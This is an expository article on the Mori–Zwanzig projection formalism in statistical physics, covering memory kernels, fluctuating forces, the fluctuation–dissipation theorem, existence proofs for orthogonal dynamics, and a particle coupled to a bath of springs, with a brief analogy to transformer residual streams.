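# Mori–Zwanzig projection and the memory and noise terms that coarse-graining leaves behind

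## What is lost when a system is described by a few variables

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism is a method from statistical physics for describing a large system with a small number of chosen quantities. It starts from the exact law of motion for the whole system and derives an exact equation for the chosen quantities. That equation has a term that depends on their present values, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a term that depends on the initial state of everything left out. This last term is usually modeled as random noise. Physicists and chemists use the method for liquids, glasses, polymers and open quantum systems, and fluid engineers use it for turbulence.

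In *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (2020), te Vrugt and Wittkowski call it remarkable and by no means obvious that a few variables can describe a system with so many particles. Their example is the Navier–Stokes equation for a flowing liquid. If density and temperature stay constant, the equation needs only the velocity of the flow at each point, although the liquid consists of an enormous number of molecules. It also needs no history, because the present flow determines how the flow will change next. Most equations of this kind have no memory term, but some need one.

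### A particle in water

A grain of dust in water jitters about, a movement known as Brownian motion that is visible through a microscope. The *state* of this system consists of the positions and velocities of the grain and every water molecule. By Newton's laws, the state at one moment determines the state at the next. The system is therefore *Markovian*, meaning that its future depends only on its present state and not on how it got there.

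An observer at the microscope measures observables, not the full state. An *observable* is any quantity that could be calculated from the state, such as the grain's velocity. In *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, Chorin and Stinis call the variables one chooses to solve for the *resolved variables*. For the grain, these are its position and velocity. The *unresolved part* is the rest of the state, here the whole arrangement of the water. If two systems have the same grain position and velocity but different arrangements of water, the two grains will move differently, so the grain's present position and velocity don't determine its future. Its past helps a little in predicting that future, because a moving grain stirs the water, which pushes on the grain a moment later.

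In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin wrote down an equation for the grain that leaves the water out:

m dv/dt = −ζv + δF(t)

Here m is the mass of the grain, v its velocity and ζ (zeta) a friction coefficient, which grows with the size of the grain and the viscosity of the water. The last term, δF(t), is a random force. Zwanzig (2001), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, explains why the random force is needed. With friction alone, the velocity would decay as exp(−ζt/m) and the grain would come to rest. But a grain in thermal equilibrium with the water has a mean squared velocity of kT/m, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The random force maintains this motion. Friction and the random force both come from the water, and equilibrium requires a fixed relation between their strengths, called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

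Given the water's initial state and Newton's laws, the random force δF(t) is in principle a known function of time. Zwanzig compares it to the random number generator in a computer, which gives the same sequence every time it starts from the same seed. Here the seed is the initial state of the water. The force looks random because nobody knows that state, and because almost any initial state gives a force with the same statistics.

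Physicists define those statistics over an imagined *ensemble*, an unlimited collection of copies of the system that start from different initial states. An *ensemble average* is the average of a quantity over all the copies. The *autocorrelation function*, an ensemble average used constantly in this subject, is the average product of a quantity now and the same quantity a time t later. For the velocity in Langevin's equation, it is (kT/m) exp(−ζt/m). A grain moving to the right now will probably still be moving to the right shortly afterwards, but after several multiples of m/ζ, its present velocity is nearly useless for predicting its later one.

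Langevin's equation is Markovian: the friction at time t depends only on the velocity at time t, and the random force at one instant is uncorrelated with the force at any other. Zwanzig treats both properties as idealisations. A collision takes some time, so the force cannot be wholly uncorrelated from one instant to the next. The friction in real problems often depends on earlier velocities too, in which case an integral over past velocities has to replace the friction term −ζv.

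### Eliminating a variable by hand

Water has too many molecules for anyone to see directly where that integral comes from. Two variables are enough to show it. Take

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x − γy

where γ (gamma) is a positive number. Together x and y form a Markovian system. Now suppose that only x is of interest, so that x is the resolved variable and y the unresolved part. The second equation is linear in y, and one can solve it as if x were a known function of time:

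y(t) = exp(−γt) y(0) + ∫ exp(−γ(t−s)) x(s) ds

with the integral running over all past times s from 0 to t. The first piece is what remains of the value y started with. The second is what x has put into y since then, with older contributions faded more. Substituting this into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = −∫ exp(−γ(t−s)) x(s) ds − exp(−γt) y(0)

The equation no longer contains y(t), but it is still exact. The integral is the memory term, and the function that weights each past moment, −exp(−γ(t−s)), is the *memory kernel*. The last term is the *fluctuating term*, which depends only on y(0), a value that an observer of x does not know. In general, the equation also has a *drift term*, which depends only on the present value of x. Here the drift term is zero, so x changes only through the memory and fluctuating terms.

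The example is essentially one from Zwanzig's book, in which he eliminates the momentum of an oscillator in a fluid and gets an equation for the position with a memory that decays exponentially. His equations reduce to the ones above when the mass and frequency are one, the random force is zero, and the momentum is written as −y.

In *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026), Wang, Benner and Heiland show that for linear systems of any size, the memory kernel is a product of three factors: how strongly the resolved variables drive the unresolved ones, how the unresolved ones evolve on their own, and how strongly they drive the resolved ones in return. In the example these are 1, exp(−γs) and −1, where s is now the elapsed time. Memory arises because x changes y, the change decays at rate γ, and what remains of it acts on x. If x had no influence on y,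 the memory term would vanish and only the fluctuating term would be left.

How much does the memory matter? That depends on how long the mark lasts. The kernel fades over a time of about 1/γ. If x hardly changes during that time, then x(s) under the integral is nearly the same as x(t), and one can take it outside. The area under exp(−γs), from zero to infinity, is 1/γ, so the memoryless guess is

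dx/dt = −x/γ

The pair of equations can be solved exactly for comparison. Differentiating dx/dt = −y and substituting for dy/dt gives the equation of a damped oscillator, d²x/dt² + γ dx/dt + x = 0. Its solutions are combinations of exponentials exp(−rt), where r solves r² − γr + 1 = 0.

For γ = 10, the two decay rates are 0.101 and 9.90. The fast part decays almost at once, leaving the slow part, whose rate the memoryless approximation puts at 0.100. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, the approximation and the exact solution both give x = 0.368 at time 10, so there is little reason to compute the memory integral in this case.

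For γ = 1 the guess predicts a steady decay at rate 1. But the quadratic now has no real solutions, so x oscillates. From the same starting point, the true x crosses zero at about t = 2.4, reaches −0.16 at about t = 3.6 and then swings back, with a full period of about 7.3. The guess never crosses zero. Adjusting its rate would not help, because an equation of the form dx/dt = −(constant) × x cannot oscillate. In the first case, x takes a hundred times longer to change than the kernel takes to fade, a wide gap that physicists call *time-scale separation*. Here the two times are about the same.

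The same gap also limits the effect of the unknown y(0). Suppose y starts at 1 and the observer assumes 0. The error shifts x by at most about 0.10 when γ = 10, and by as much as 0.55 when γ = 1. The fluctuating term in this example decays because the −γy term in the second equation damps y. The fluctuating force on a grain in water persists because the molecules keep moving.

Memory lasts longest when a system has no damping. Wang and colleagues work through the example of a frictionless oscillator described only by its position. Its memory kernel is constant, so the position a thousand oscillations ago has as much weight in the memory term as the current position.

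Zwanzig concludes from the elimination that removing variables from a Markovian system makes it non-Markovian. Conversely, he notes, one can remove an exponentially fading memory by adding a variable, as putting y back does here. Taken literally, the general rule is a little too strong, because much depends on which variable one keeps. For γ = 10, if one keeps the combination z = x − 0.101y instead of x, a line of algebra shows that z decays at the rate 0.101 exactly, with neither a memory term nor a fluctuating term, even though the system is the same. In *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* (2026), Widder and Schilling construct, for a broad class of systems, sets of "slow" and "fast" variables between which the memory term vanishes. They warn that the name "memory term" can mislead, because the term expresses a coupling between the two sets and need not have anything to do with memory.

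Replacing the true rate of change with its ensemble average, given the present values of the resolved variables, does not generally produce an accurate reduced model. In the two-variable example, if y is zero on average whatever the value of x, this gives dx/dt = 0, and x never moves. Chorin and Stinis test the approach on two oscillators with a nonlinear coupling. They fix the starting position and momentum of one oscillator, draw those of the other from a thermal distribution, solve the full equations many times and average the results. The true average decays because the known starting values provide less and less information about the present state, but the solution of the averaged equations oscillates forever. The averaged equations are more accurate early on than setting the unresolved variables to zero, as many computations implicitly do, but they fail to reproduce the long-term decay.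 Chorin and Stinis conclude that a reduced description of a nonlinear system generally needs both memory and noise.

The exact equation, with both the memory and noise terms, reproduces the full system. Wang and colleagues simulated a chain of five damped oscillators, of which they observed three, and a damped wave on a square with one quarter hidden. In both cases, the curves for the observed part matched the full solution up to the error of the numerical time steps. This is more a check on the algebra than a practical success, because they derived the memory kernel from the known equations of the hidden part. They note that the exact equation is not yet a model for the observed variables alone. Someone without access to the hidden part has to estimate the kernel and assume something about the hidden initial state.

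### Where the formalism came from

We could solve for y by hand because there were only two equations and both were linear. Sadao Nakajima, Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori found the general method between 1958 and 1965. Widder (2026), in *Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, traces it to the study of transport (how heat, charge and particles spread) and irreversibility (why they spread in only one direction of time, even though the laws for the molecules work equally well in both).

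Nakajima (1958), in *On Quantum Theory of Transport Phenomena*, wanted a quantum theory of steady diffusion that would hold for strongly interacting particles, for which the usual kinetic equation fails. One step of the argument splits the density matrix, the quantum counterpart of an ensemble, into two parts and eliminates one of them, much as the calculation above eliminates y. Zwanzig's papers of 1960 and 1961 derived an exact equation for the probabilities of a system's large-scale quantities, in which a response may lag behind its cause. Mori (1965), in *Transport, Collective Motion, and Brownian Motion*, rewrote the equation of motion itself as a generalised form of Langevin's, with a drift, a memory and a fluctuating term, so that one theory could cover all three subjects in the title. The name *generalised Langevin equation* comes from Mori's version.

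### A transformer seen the same way

The two-variable calculation also holds when x and y are not physical quantities. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in a text as a row of word fragments and processes it in a fixed sequence of steps, its *layers*. At each position in the text, the network keeps a running *activation* (a vector of numbers inside the network) called the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds its output to them. If depth takes the place of time, the state is the residual stream at all positions together. The next layer uses only that state, so the network is Markovian from layer to layer. Each layer has its own rule, however, whereas Newton's laws do not change over time. A researcher who follows only a few readable quantities in the stream, such as those a sparse autoencoder extracts, is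 in the same position as the observer with the microscope. The rest of the stream still goes into the next layer, and it may depend on the values the chosen quantities had several layers earlier, as y depends on earlier values of x.

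## The exact equation for the chosen variables

The hand calculation fails if the equation for y contains a term such as y² or sin y, because there is usually no formula for y to substitute. The general method avoids this problem by following observables instead of states. The rate of change of a sum of two observables is the sum of their rates of change, even when the state evolves nonlinearly. Observables therefore always evolve linearly, and the steps of the hand calculation still apply.

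### The operators

The *Liouville operator*, L, turns an observable into its rate of change, which is also an observable. In the two-variable example, Lx = −y and Ly = x − γy. The product rule gives the rest, such as L(x²) = 2x(Lx) = −2xy. For a mechanical system, L follows from Newton's laws.

For each starting state, exp(tL)A is the value that the observable A will have at time t, so exp(tL)x is x(t). Finding exp(tL) explicitly means solving the whole system, which is impossible in practice for something like a glass of water. The derivation needs only the fact that the rate of change of A at time t is exp(tL)LA, which is the observable LA evaluated at the state the system has reached by then.

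The *projection* P keeps the part of an observable that one can write in terms of the resolved variables, and its complement Q = 1 − P keeps the rest. Applying P a second time changes nothing. Mori and Zwanzig define P differently, but the derivation is the same for both definitions. In the example, let P average over y while holding x fixed, and suppose y averages to zero at every value of x. Then Px = x and Py = 0.

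### Splitting the rate of change

The rate of change of x at time t is exp(tL)Lx. Since P + Q = 1, it has two parts:

dx/dt = exp(tL) PLx + exp(tL) QLx

The first part is the drift term. PLx depends only on the resolved variables, and exp(tL) evaluates it at their present values. The second part is still a problem, because it depends on the unresolved part at time t, which the resolved variables have been influencing ever since the start. In the hand calculation, y(t) was a similar mixture of what remained of y(0) and what x had put into y since. The *Dyson–Duhamel identity* separates the two in general:

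exp(tL) = exp(tQL) + ∫ exp(sL) PL exp((t−s)QL) ds

with s running from 0 to t. To derive it, consider the product exp(sL) exp((t−s)QL). At s = 0 the product is exp(tQL), and at s = t it is exp(tL). Its derivative with respect to s is exp(sL)(L − QL) exp((t−s)QL), and L − QL is PL. Integrating this derivative from 0 to t gives the difference between the two ends, which is the identity.

The new operator, exp(tQL), generates the *orthogonal dynamics*. In this artificial evolution, L produces a rate of change at each moment, and Q removes whatever part of it the resolved variables can express. Let F(t) = exp(tQL)QLx, which is the unresolved part of the initial rate of change after a time t of this evolution. Applying the identity to QLx then gives the generalised Langevin equation:

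dx/dt = exp(tL) PLx + ∫ exp(sL) PLF(t−s) ds + F(t)

The last term is the fluctuating term F, which depends only on the initial state. The integral is the memory term. Under the true dynamics, part of the rate of change of F can be expressed in terms of the resolved variables. The orthogonal dynamics discards that part, and the memory term restores it, evaluated at the resolved variables' values at the earlier time s.

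In the example, we can compute each term explicitly. Since Lx = −y and Py = 0, the drift is zero and F starts as −y. Applying L to −y gives −x + γy. Q removes the −x, which leaves γy, or −γ times −y. So F decays at rate γ, and F(t) = −exp(−γt) y(0), the same fluctuating term as before. P keeps the −x that Q removed, so PLF(t−s) = −exp(−γ(t−s)) x. Then exp(sL) turns x into x(s), and the integral becomes the memory term from the hand calculation.

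The orthogonal dynamics in this example is dy/dt = −γy, the second equation with x removed. The orthogonal dynamics of nonlinear systems are seldom this simple to interpret. Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems*, write the orthogonal dynamics as a partial differential equation whose unknown, F, is a function of the complete initial state. For a liquid, F has as many arguments as there are molecular positions and velocities, so the kernel takes a great deal of computation. For linear systems the equation has a solution in terms of matrices, but their dimensions are still much larger than the number of resolved variables.

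### Mori's fit and Zwanzig's average

Defining P requires an ensemble. The notation ⟨AB⟩ means the ensemble average of the product of A and B. Two quantities are *orthogonal* if this average is zero, which for quantities with zero mean is the same as being uncorrelated.

Mori's projection is the best linear fit. For a single resolved variable x with zero mean, it is

PA = (⟨Ax⟩ / ⟨x²⟩) x

Mori's projection of A is the regression line through a scatter plot of A against x. Zwanzig's projection is the conditional expectation, so PA is the average of A over all members of the ensemble that have the same value of x. It is the best fit to A by any function of x, not only a linear one.

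If x has a standard Gaussian distribution, then ⟨x⁴⟩ = 3, so Mori's projection of x³ onto x is 3x. The remainder, x³ − 3x, counts as unresolved, although anyone who knows x can calculate it. Zwanzig's projection keeps all of x³.

Mori's projection leads to a linear equation:

dx/dt = ωx + ∫ K(s) x(t−s) ds + F(t)

Here ω (omega) is a constant and the memory kernel K depends only on the elapsed time s. With several resolved variables, ω and K become matrices. The system's forces may be strongly nonlinear, but K and F account for whatever a linear fit to them leaves out.

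With Zwanzig's projection, the drift is the average rate of change at the present value of x, and it is usually nonlinear. In thermal equilibrium it has a simple form. Let q be the position of one particle and V the potential energy, which depends on q and on all the other positions. The probability of finding the particle at q, p(q), is proportional to exp(−V/kT) integrated over the other positions. Differentiating the logarithm of p(q) brings down a factor −(∂V/∂q)/kT, averaged over the states in which the particle is at q. Since −∂V/∂q is the force on the particle, its average force at q is

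kT d(log p)/dq = −dW/dq, where W(q) = −kT log p(q)

W is a free energy called the *potential of mean force*, and it is low wherever the particle spends much of its time. If the particle spends most of its time around two separate positions, W has two wells with a barrier between them, and Zwanzig's drift pushes the particle towards the bottom of whichever well it is in. Mori's drift can represent only the force of a linear spring.

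Modellers often want Zwanzig's drift together with Mori's simple kernel. The derivation permits this because the split of the rate of change and the Dyson–Duhamel identity can use different projections. Héry, Tepper and Netz (2026), in *Comparison of different exact generalized Langevin equations*, derive four equations for one coordinate in this way. The kernel depends on the coordinate in two of them but not in the other two, and one equation in each pair includes an effective kinetic energy in its potential. All four are exact for the same motion, but they generally have different memory kernels. A kernel therefore depends on the choice of projection as well as the system, so two groups can correctly report different kernels for the same molecule.

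### What is known about the fluctuating term

The fluctuating term F starts in the unresolved part, because F(0) = QLx. Every later change in F also passes through Q, so PF(t) = 0 at all times. With Mori's projection, this means that F(t) is uncorrelated with the initial value of the resolved variable, or ⟨F(t)x(0)⟩ = 0. With Zwanzig's projection, the condition is stronger because F(t) averages to zero over all ensemble members that start from a given x(0), so it is uncorrelated with every function of x(0).

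F(t) is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the initial value, x(0). In the example, F(t) is proportional to y(0), which starts to affect x immediately, so F is correlated with x at later times. Orthogonality also does not make F Gaussian or make it vary faster than x. Those are extra assumptions modellers make when they replace F with a noise model.

For Mori's projection, orthogonality also leads to a relation between memory and noise. Applying the formula for P to LF(s) gives the kernel:

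K(s) = ⟨(LF(s)) x⟩ / ⟨x²⟩

Now suppose that the ensemble is *stationary*, meaning that its averages stay the same while its members move. Then the average rate of change of any observable is zero. For the product F(s)x, the product rule gives

⟨(LF(s)) x⟩ + ⟨F(s) Lx⟩ = 0

so one can move L from F(s) to x at the price of a minus sign. But Lx is ωx + F(0), and F(s) is uncorrelated with x. What remains is

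K(s) = −⟨F(s)F(0)⟩ / ⟨x²⟩

This is the *second fluctuation–dissipation theorem*. Apart from a constant factor, the memory kernel is the autocorrelation function of the fluctuating term. If the kernel decays almost instantly, the theorem reduces to the relation between friction and random force in Langevin's original equation. The argument also works for x², whose average rate of change is 2⟨x Lx⟩. This rate must be zero, so ω is zero, and Mori's equation for a single real variable in a stationary ensemble has no drift term.

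The proof needs Mori's projection, a stationary ensemble, and a resolved variable whose value and rate of change both have finite mean squares. The ensemble in the two-variable example is not stationary, because the damping brings every member to rest. The example's kernel is −exp(−γs) however widely y(0) varies, while ⟨F(s)F(0)⟩ is exp(−γs)⟨y(0)²⟩, so the theorem's formula gives the right kernel only if the initial mean squares of x and y are equal. Adding a random force to the equation for y, just strong enough to keep ⟨y²⟩ equal to ⟨x²⟩, repairs the example. The ensemble can then be stationary, the fluctuating term no longer dies away, and the theorem holds.

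A stationary ensemble may be hard to find outside thermal equilibrium. Xing and Kim (2009), in *Application of the projection operator formalism to non-Hamiltonian dynamics*, address this problem for systems with random forces, such as networks of chemical reactions. They show that such a system is equivalent to a mechanical system, a particle coupled to many oscillators, whose equilibrium distribution serves as the stationary ensemble. They first test this on a pair of noisy linear equations much like the repaired example. The relation between kernel and noise is not apparent after they eliminate one variable by hand, but it becomes visible once they multiply the equations by a suitable matrix.

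*On the generalized Langevin equation and the Mori projection operator technique* (Widder, Zimmer and Schilling, 2026) gives a more general formula for non-stationary ensembles. It replaces F(0) with a quantity that depends on how the ensemble changes, so the kernel is no longer just the autocorrelation function of the noise.

### Why the theorem fails for many nonlinear models

Molecular simulations often combine a potential of mean force, a linear memory term and noise that obeys the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Glatzel and Schilling (2021) show in *The Interplay between Memory and Potentials of Mean Force* that this combination is not exact and that, in general, one cannot derive it as a controlled approximation.

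The mixed equations that Héry and colleagues derive show what goes wrong. If the drift is nonlinear and the memory comes from Mori's projection, the kernel contains both the autocorrelation function of F, as in the theorem, and the correlation between F(t) and the drift at time zero. For a linear drift the second correlation vanishes, since F is uncorrelated with the initial coordinate and velocity. But Mori's projection does not make F uncorrelated with a nonlinear function of the coordinate, so with a nonlinear drift part of the second correlation can remain. It vanishes under the additional condition that F(t) averages to zero for each starting value of the coordinate.

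Jung and Jung (2026), in *Limits of the Non-Linear Generalized Langevin Equation*, examine how much this harms the model. They find that nonlinear forces become correlated with the noise, which alters the fluctuation–dissipation theorem and makes the noise depend on position. For weakly nonlinear forces, adjusting the kernel iteratively or using noise consistent with the microscopic dynamics partly repairs the model. When the potential has high barriers or shoulders, the iterative adjustment fails, and the model no longer reproduces the microscopic motion.

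Héry and colleagues argue that no one should have expected the theorem to hold for these equations, because the properties that the projection guarantees are too weak to imply it. They object to explanations that attribute the theorem's failure to the shape of the potential, and their own explanation seems better. They also find conditions under which an equation with a nonlinear potential does satisfy a version of the theorem, with a kernel that depends on the coordinate. But a modeller who has already assumed the theorem for a protein with a high barrier has the same problem under either explanation.

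### Finding the kernel without the orthogonal dynamics

For Mori's equation, one can avoid the orthogonal dynamics altogether. Multiply the equation by x(0) and take the ensemble average. The fluctuating term drops out because it is uncorrelated with x(0). If the ensemble is stationary and x is a single real variable, so that ω = 0, this leaves an equation for the autocorrelation function C(t) = ⟨x(t)x(0)⟩:

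dC/dt = ∫ K(s) C(t−s) ds

Differentiating once more and rearranging gives

K(t) C(0) = C″(t) − ∫ K(s) C′(t−s) ds

where each prime stands for a time derivative. This is a *Volterra equation*: the unknown function K appears inside an integral that runs only from 0 to t. One can therefore solve it step by step, since each new value of K depends only on C and on earlier values of K.

In the repaired example with γ = 1 and ⟨x²⟩ = 1, the autocorrelation function obeys C″ + C′ + C = 0, starting from C = 1 with zero slope. At t = 0 the integral is zero and C″ is −1, so K(0) = −1. At t = 0.1, C″ is −0.90016, and estimating the integral from its two end points gives 0.00475, so K(0.1) is approximately −0.90491. The exact value is −exp(−0.1) = −0.90484.

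Anyone who can measure or simulate x for long enough can obtain the kernel K without knowing anything about the unresolved part. Conversely, K determines C up to a constant factor, so the two functions contain the same information. Widder and Schilling note that it is often simpler to analyse C directly, because computing K from it adds numerical error.

### A theorem that holds by construction

Widder and Schilling extend this approach to derive the whole of Mori's equation without a projection. They take any continuous function g and define f(t) as what remains of dx/dt after subtracting ∫ g(s) x(t−s) ds, so the equation holds for every g. They then require g and f to satisfy the second fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Substituting the definition of f into this condition gives a Volterra equation for g, which has exactly one solution. The resulting g is Mori's kernel, and f is his fluctuating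 term. A short calculation then shows that f is uncorrelated with x(0) and that its statistics don't change over time.

They conclude that the theorem holds by construction and that one should regard it as the definition of the kernel. Every stationary system has such a kernel, so Mori's equation alone doesn't reveal any special structure in the dynamics. *Brownian motion from molecular dynamics* (2010) had already made part of this argument, showing that, given the generalised Langevin equation and the correlation between force and momentum, the theorem and the equation for the autocorrelation function imply each other.

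The criticism is correct. A simulated molecule satisfying Mori's equation is not evidence for anything, because the daily temperature in Paris would satisfy it too if its statistics were stationary. The physical information is in the particular kernel and in the statistics of F beyond its autocorrelation function. For example, it is a fact about water that the kernel for a heavy grain fades much faster than the grain's velocity changes.

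### Does the orthogonal dynamics exist?

A second criticism concerns the Dyson–Duhamel identity. The derivation above treats exp(tQL) as an ordinary exponential, but for an operator on functions that may have no meaning. The operator exp(tL) is well defined because it describes how the real system moves. But exp(tQL) describes the orthogonal dynamics, which is artificial, so its existence needs proof. Widder and colleagues quote Dror Givon, Ole Hald and Raz Kupferman, who complained in 2005 that physicists had "always taken for granted" that the equation for the orthogonal dynamics has well-behaved solutions.

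Mori's projection causes no difficulty because PL is *bounded*, meaning that the size of PLA is at most a fixed multiple of the size of A. QL is L minus PL, and subtracting a bounded operator from L still leaves a well-defined evolution by a standard theorem, so the identity follows.

For Zwanzig's projection, PL usually has no such limit. Widder and Schilling show this for a frictionless oscillator with position q and momentum p, when q is the resolved variable. In the thermal ensemble, the functions exp(nq − n²), for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., each have a mean square of 1, but their rates of change have a mean square of n². Zwanzig's projection keeps every function of q, including all of these, so the rates of change have no upper limit. The Dyson–Duhamel identity is then an equation for the orthogonal dynamics, and the textbook derivation assumes that it has a solution. This leaves a gap in the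 usual proof, though nobody has shown that the resulting equation is wrong.

Givon, Hald and Kupferman proved that, for mechanical systems in a stationary ensemble, the orthogonal dynamics under Zwanzig's projection has at least one *weak solution*. A weak solution satisfies the equation when both sides are multiplied by smooth test functions and integrated, but it may not be smooth enough to satisfy the equation at each moment. In August 2026, Widder extended the result to a large class of systems that may have friction and whose ensemble may change over time. The main requirement is that observables grow no faster than some fixed exponential. For example, the proof covers a damped oscillator whose initial states all lie within a disc.

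That proof shows that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. Widder shows that there is at most one sufficiently smooth solution, without showing that a smooth one exists. Several weak solutions could therefore exist, each with a different F, which would make the fluctuating term ambiguous.

In *Existence and Uniqueness Proof for the Transport Equation*, Widder (2026) later proved that the equation has exactly one solution under narrower conditions. The proof adds a small artificial viscosity to the equation, which smooths its solutions, and shows that they stay under control as the viscosity shrinks to zero. It requires a Gaussian ensemble and a limit on how fast any state can move. Ordinary mechanics violates the second requirement because momenta can be arbitrarily large. The proof therefore doesn't cover even the frictionless oscillator, although its thermal ensemble is Gaussian.

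### Whether the memory term is about memory

The derivation shows why Widder and Schilling regard the memory term as a coupling. The term appears only when the true dynamics carries quantities from the unresolved part into the resolved one. If quantities in the unresolved part always stay there, F never acquires a part that the resolved variables can express, so PLF is zero and the memory term vanishes.

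Widder and Schilling's division into slow and fast variables has this property. They call a variable slow if its rate of change is at most some frequency Ω times its own size, its second derivative at most Ω² times its size, and so on for all higher derivatives. Limiting only the rate of change would not be enough, because the sum of two variables that meet that limit can fail it when the variables largely cancel but their rates of change do not. With the limits on all derivatives, the slow variables form a set that P can project onto, and the set evolves on its own, so no memory term appears.

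Mori's projection can also produce a memory kernel when the chosen variable is Markovian. For example, a particle's position x is Markovian if it obeys dx/dt = −x³ plus a random force that is uncorrelated from one instant to the next. Mori's projection replaces −x³ with its best linear fit and treats the remainder as unresolved, although x determines it. The remainder later affects x, and Mori's equation accounts for this with a memory term. Zwanzig's projection keeps −x³ in the drift, so its equation has no memory term.

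Even so, the name "memory" is often apt. In the two-variable example, someone who sees only x can predict it better by looking at its past. But one cannot tell from a kernel alone how much the past matters, because part of the kernel may come from a poor choice of variables or from fitting a straight line to a curve.

### What remains useful

The proofs of Mori's equation are complete, and the doubts concern how people use it. Widder and Schilling, for instance, argue that a Mori equation fitted to data and driven by Gaussian noise reproduces only the statistics used to fit it.

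Nonlinear equations can work well even when their assumptions hold only approximately. Héry and colleagues tested theirs on existing simulations of villin, a small protein that folds quickly. Their coordinate was the fraction of the folded protein's internal contacts that are in place. The equations are simplest if the velocity of the coordinate has a Gaussian distribution at each value of the coordinate, which is not strictly true here. Two versions in which the effective mass varies with the coordinate still closely reproduced the joint distribution of coordinate and velocity. A version with constant mass reproduced only the distribution of the coordinate. The kernels extracted with the three versions were nearly identical, but the fluctuating forces were roughly Gaussian with constant mass and clearly non-Gaussian with varying mass. Whether Gaussian noise is a reasonable model can therefore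 depend on which equation one uses for the same data.

The formalism is most useful when information about the kernel and the noise comes from a source other than the resolved variable's trajectory. Widder and Schilling exempt this case from their criticism, since the equation can predict something new if one has good estimates of its terms in advance. Those estimates require knowing enough about the unresolved part to work out how it responds, which is easiest when its equations are linear.

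## A particle coupled to many springs

A set of masses on springs is the simplest unresolved part with linear equations. George Ford, Mark Kac and Peter Mazur used one in 1965 to model Brownian motion. Zwanzig's *Nonlinear generalized Langevin equations* (1973) showed that only the surroundings have to be linear, and that the particle can move in any potential. Amir Caldeira and Anthony Leggett studied a quantum version in the 1980s. According to *Fokker-Planck Equations as Scaling Limits of Reversible Quantum Systems* (Castella, Erdős and colleagues, 2000), Caldeira and Leggett obtained an equation with friction for the quantum particle at high temperature, but without a rigorous proof.

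### Solving for the springs

Let a particle of mass M, position x and momentum p move along a line in a potential U(x). Springs connect it to N other masses, which together form the *bath*. The jth of these has mass m_j, position q_j and momentum p_j, and its spring has stiffness c_j. The *Hamiltonian*, which is the total energy written in terms of positions and momenta, is

H = p²/2M + U(x) + Σ [p_j²/2m_j + c_j(q_j − x)²/2]

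where the sum runs over all the springs. Kupferman, Stuart and colleagues (2002), in *Long Term Behaviour of Large Mechanical Systems with Random Initial Data*, use this form. Zwanzig's has bath masses of 1 and separate coupling constants, but rescaling each q_j turns one form into the other.

With v for the particle's velocity, the equations of motion are

M dv/dt = −U′(x) + Σ c_j(q_j − x)

m_j d²q_j/dt² = −c_j(q_j − x)

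The resolved variables are x and v. As with y in the two-variable example, one can solve the second equation as if x were a known function of time. If the particle stayed still, mass j would oscillate about it at the frequency ω_j = √(c_j/m_j). For a moving particle, the stretch of spring j is

q_j(t) − x(t) = [q_j(0) − x(0)] cos ω_j t + [p_j(0)/m_jω_j] sin ω_j t − ∫ cos(ω_j(t−s)) v(s) ds

with s running from 0 to t. Substituting this into the particle's equation gives

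M dv/dt = −U′(x) − ∫ K(t−s) v(s) ds + F(t)

K(t) = Σ c_j cos ω_j t

F(t) = Σ c_j { [q_j(0) − x(0)] cos ω_j t + [p_j(0)/m_jω_j] sin ω_j t }

The kernel K is a sum of cosines, each weighted by the stiffness of its spring. Here K multiplies past velocities and the minus sign is written outside it, so a positive K opposes the motion. In a short time ds, the particle moves v(s) ds and changes the stretch of every spring by that amount. Each mass oscillates in response, and at the later time t the extra force from spring j is −c_j cos(ω_j(t−s)) v(s) ds. The memory term adds up these forces over all springs and all past moments.

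The equation is exact for any number of springs and any coupling strength. Zwanzig points out that it also holds far from thermal equilibrium and that, unlike Mori's equation, it allows an arbitrary nonlinear force.

Zwanzig's projection gives the same three terms. At fixed x and v, the average stretch of every spring in the thermal ensemble is zero, so the average force is −U′(x) and the potential of mean force is U. The orthogonal dynamics is the motion the bath would have with the particle clamped at its starting point, and F(t) is the force the bath would exert on the clamped particle.

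Glatzel and Schilling's objection to combining a potential of mean force with a linear memory term therefore doesn't apply to this model. But small changes to the model bring the difficulty back. Suppose the energy of each spring is c_j(q_j − a(x))²/2, where a(x) is a curved function of the particle's position. The bath's equations are still linear in q_j, and the same steps give the memory force

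−a′(x(t)) ∫ K(t−s) a′(x(s)) v(s) ds

The friction now depends on the particle's current and past positions, and the fluctuating term is also multiplied by a′(x(t)). *Ergodic properties of quasi-Markovian generalized Langevin equations with configuration dependent noise* (2018) calls this version the Kac–Zwanzig model and calls the version with plain springs the Ford–Kac model. In *Position-dependent memory kernel in generalized Langevin equations*, Vroylandt and Monmarché (2022) consider mechanical systems in equilibrium more generally. They derive an equation with a nonlinear force and friction linear in the velocity, but only by letting the kernel depend on position.

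### Noise from unknown starting values

F(t) depends only on the masses, the stiffnesses, and the starting positions and momenta, not on the potential U. If the system ran twice from the same starting values but with different potentials, the particle would follow two different paths under the same F(t). As with the grain in water, F looks random only to someone who does not know the bath's 2N starting values.

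Without those values, one has to assume a distribution. Suppose the bath starts in thermal equilibrium around the particle's initial position, so that the probability of a set of starting values is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the bath including the springs. The initial stretches and momenta are then independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The mean square is kT/c_j for the stretch of spring j and m_j kT for the momentum p_j. In the average of F(t)F(t′), only the products of a variable with itself survive, and since m_jω_j² = c_j, what remains is

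⟨F(t)F(t′)⟩ = kT Σ c_j [cos ω_j t cos ω_j t′ + sin ω_j t sin ω_j t′] = kT K(t−t′)

This is the second fluctuation–dissipation theorem for the spring model. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so F is exactly Gaussian even for a single spring.

Replacing the fluctuating term with a noise model is usually an approximation, as Vroylandt and Monmarché note. In the spring model, however, the initial stretches are independent of x(0) and v(0), so Gaussian noise with correlation kT K gives the particle exactly the statistics it has in the full system. The replacement loses only the ability to predict the particle's path in a particular run.

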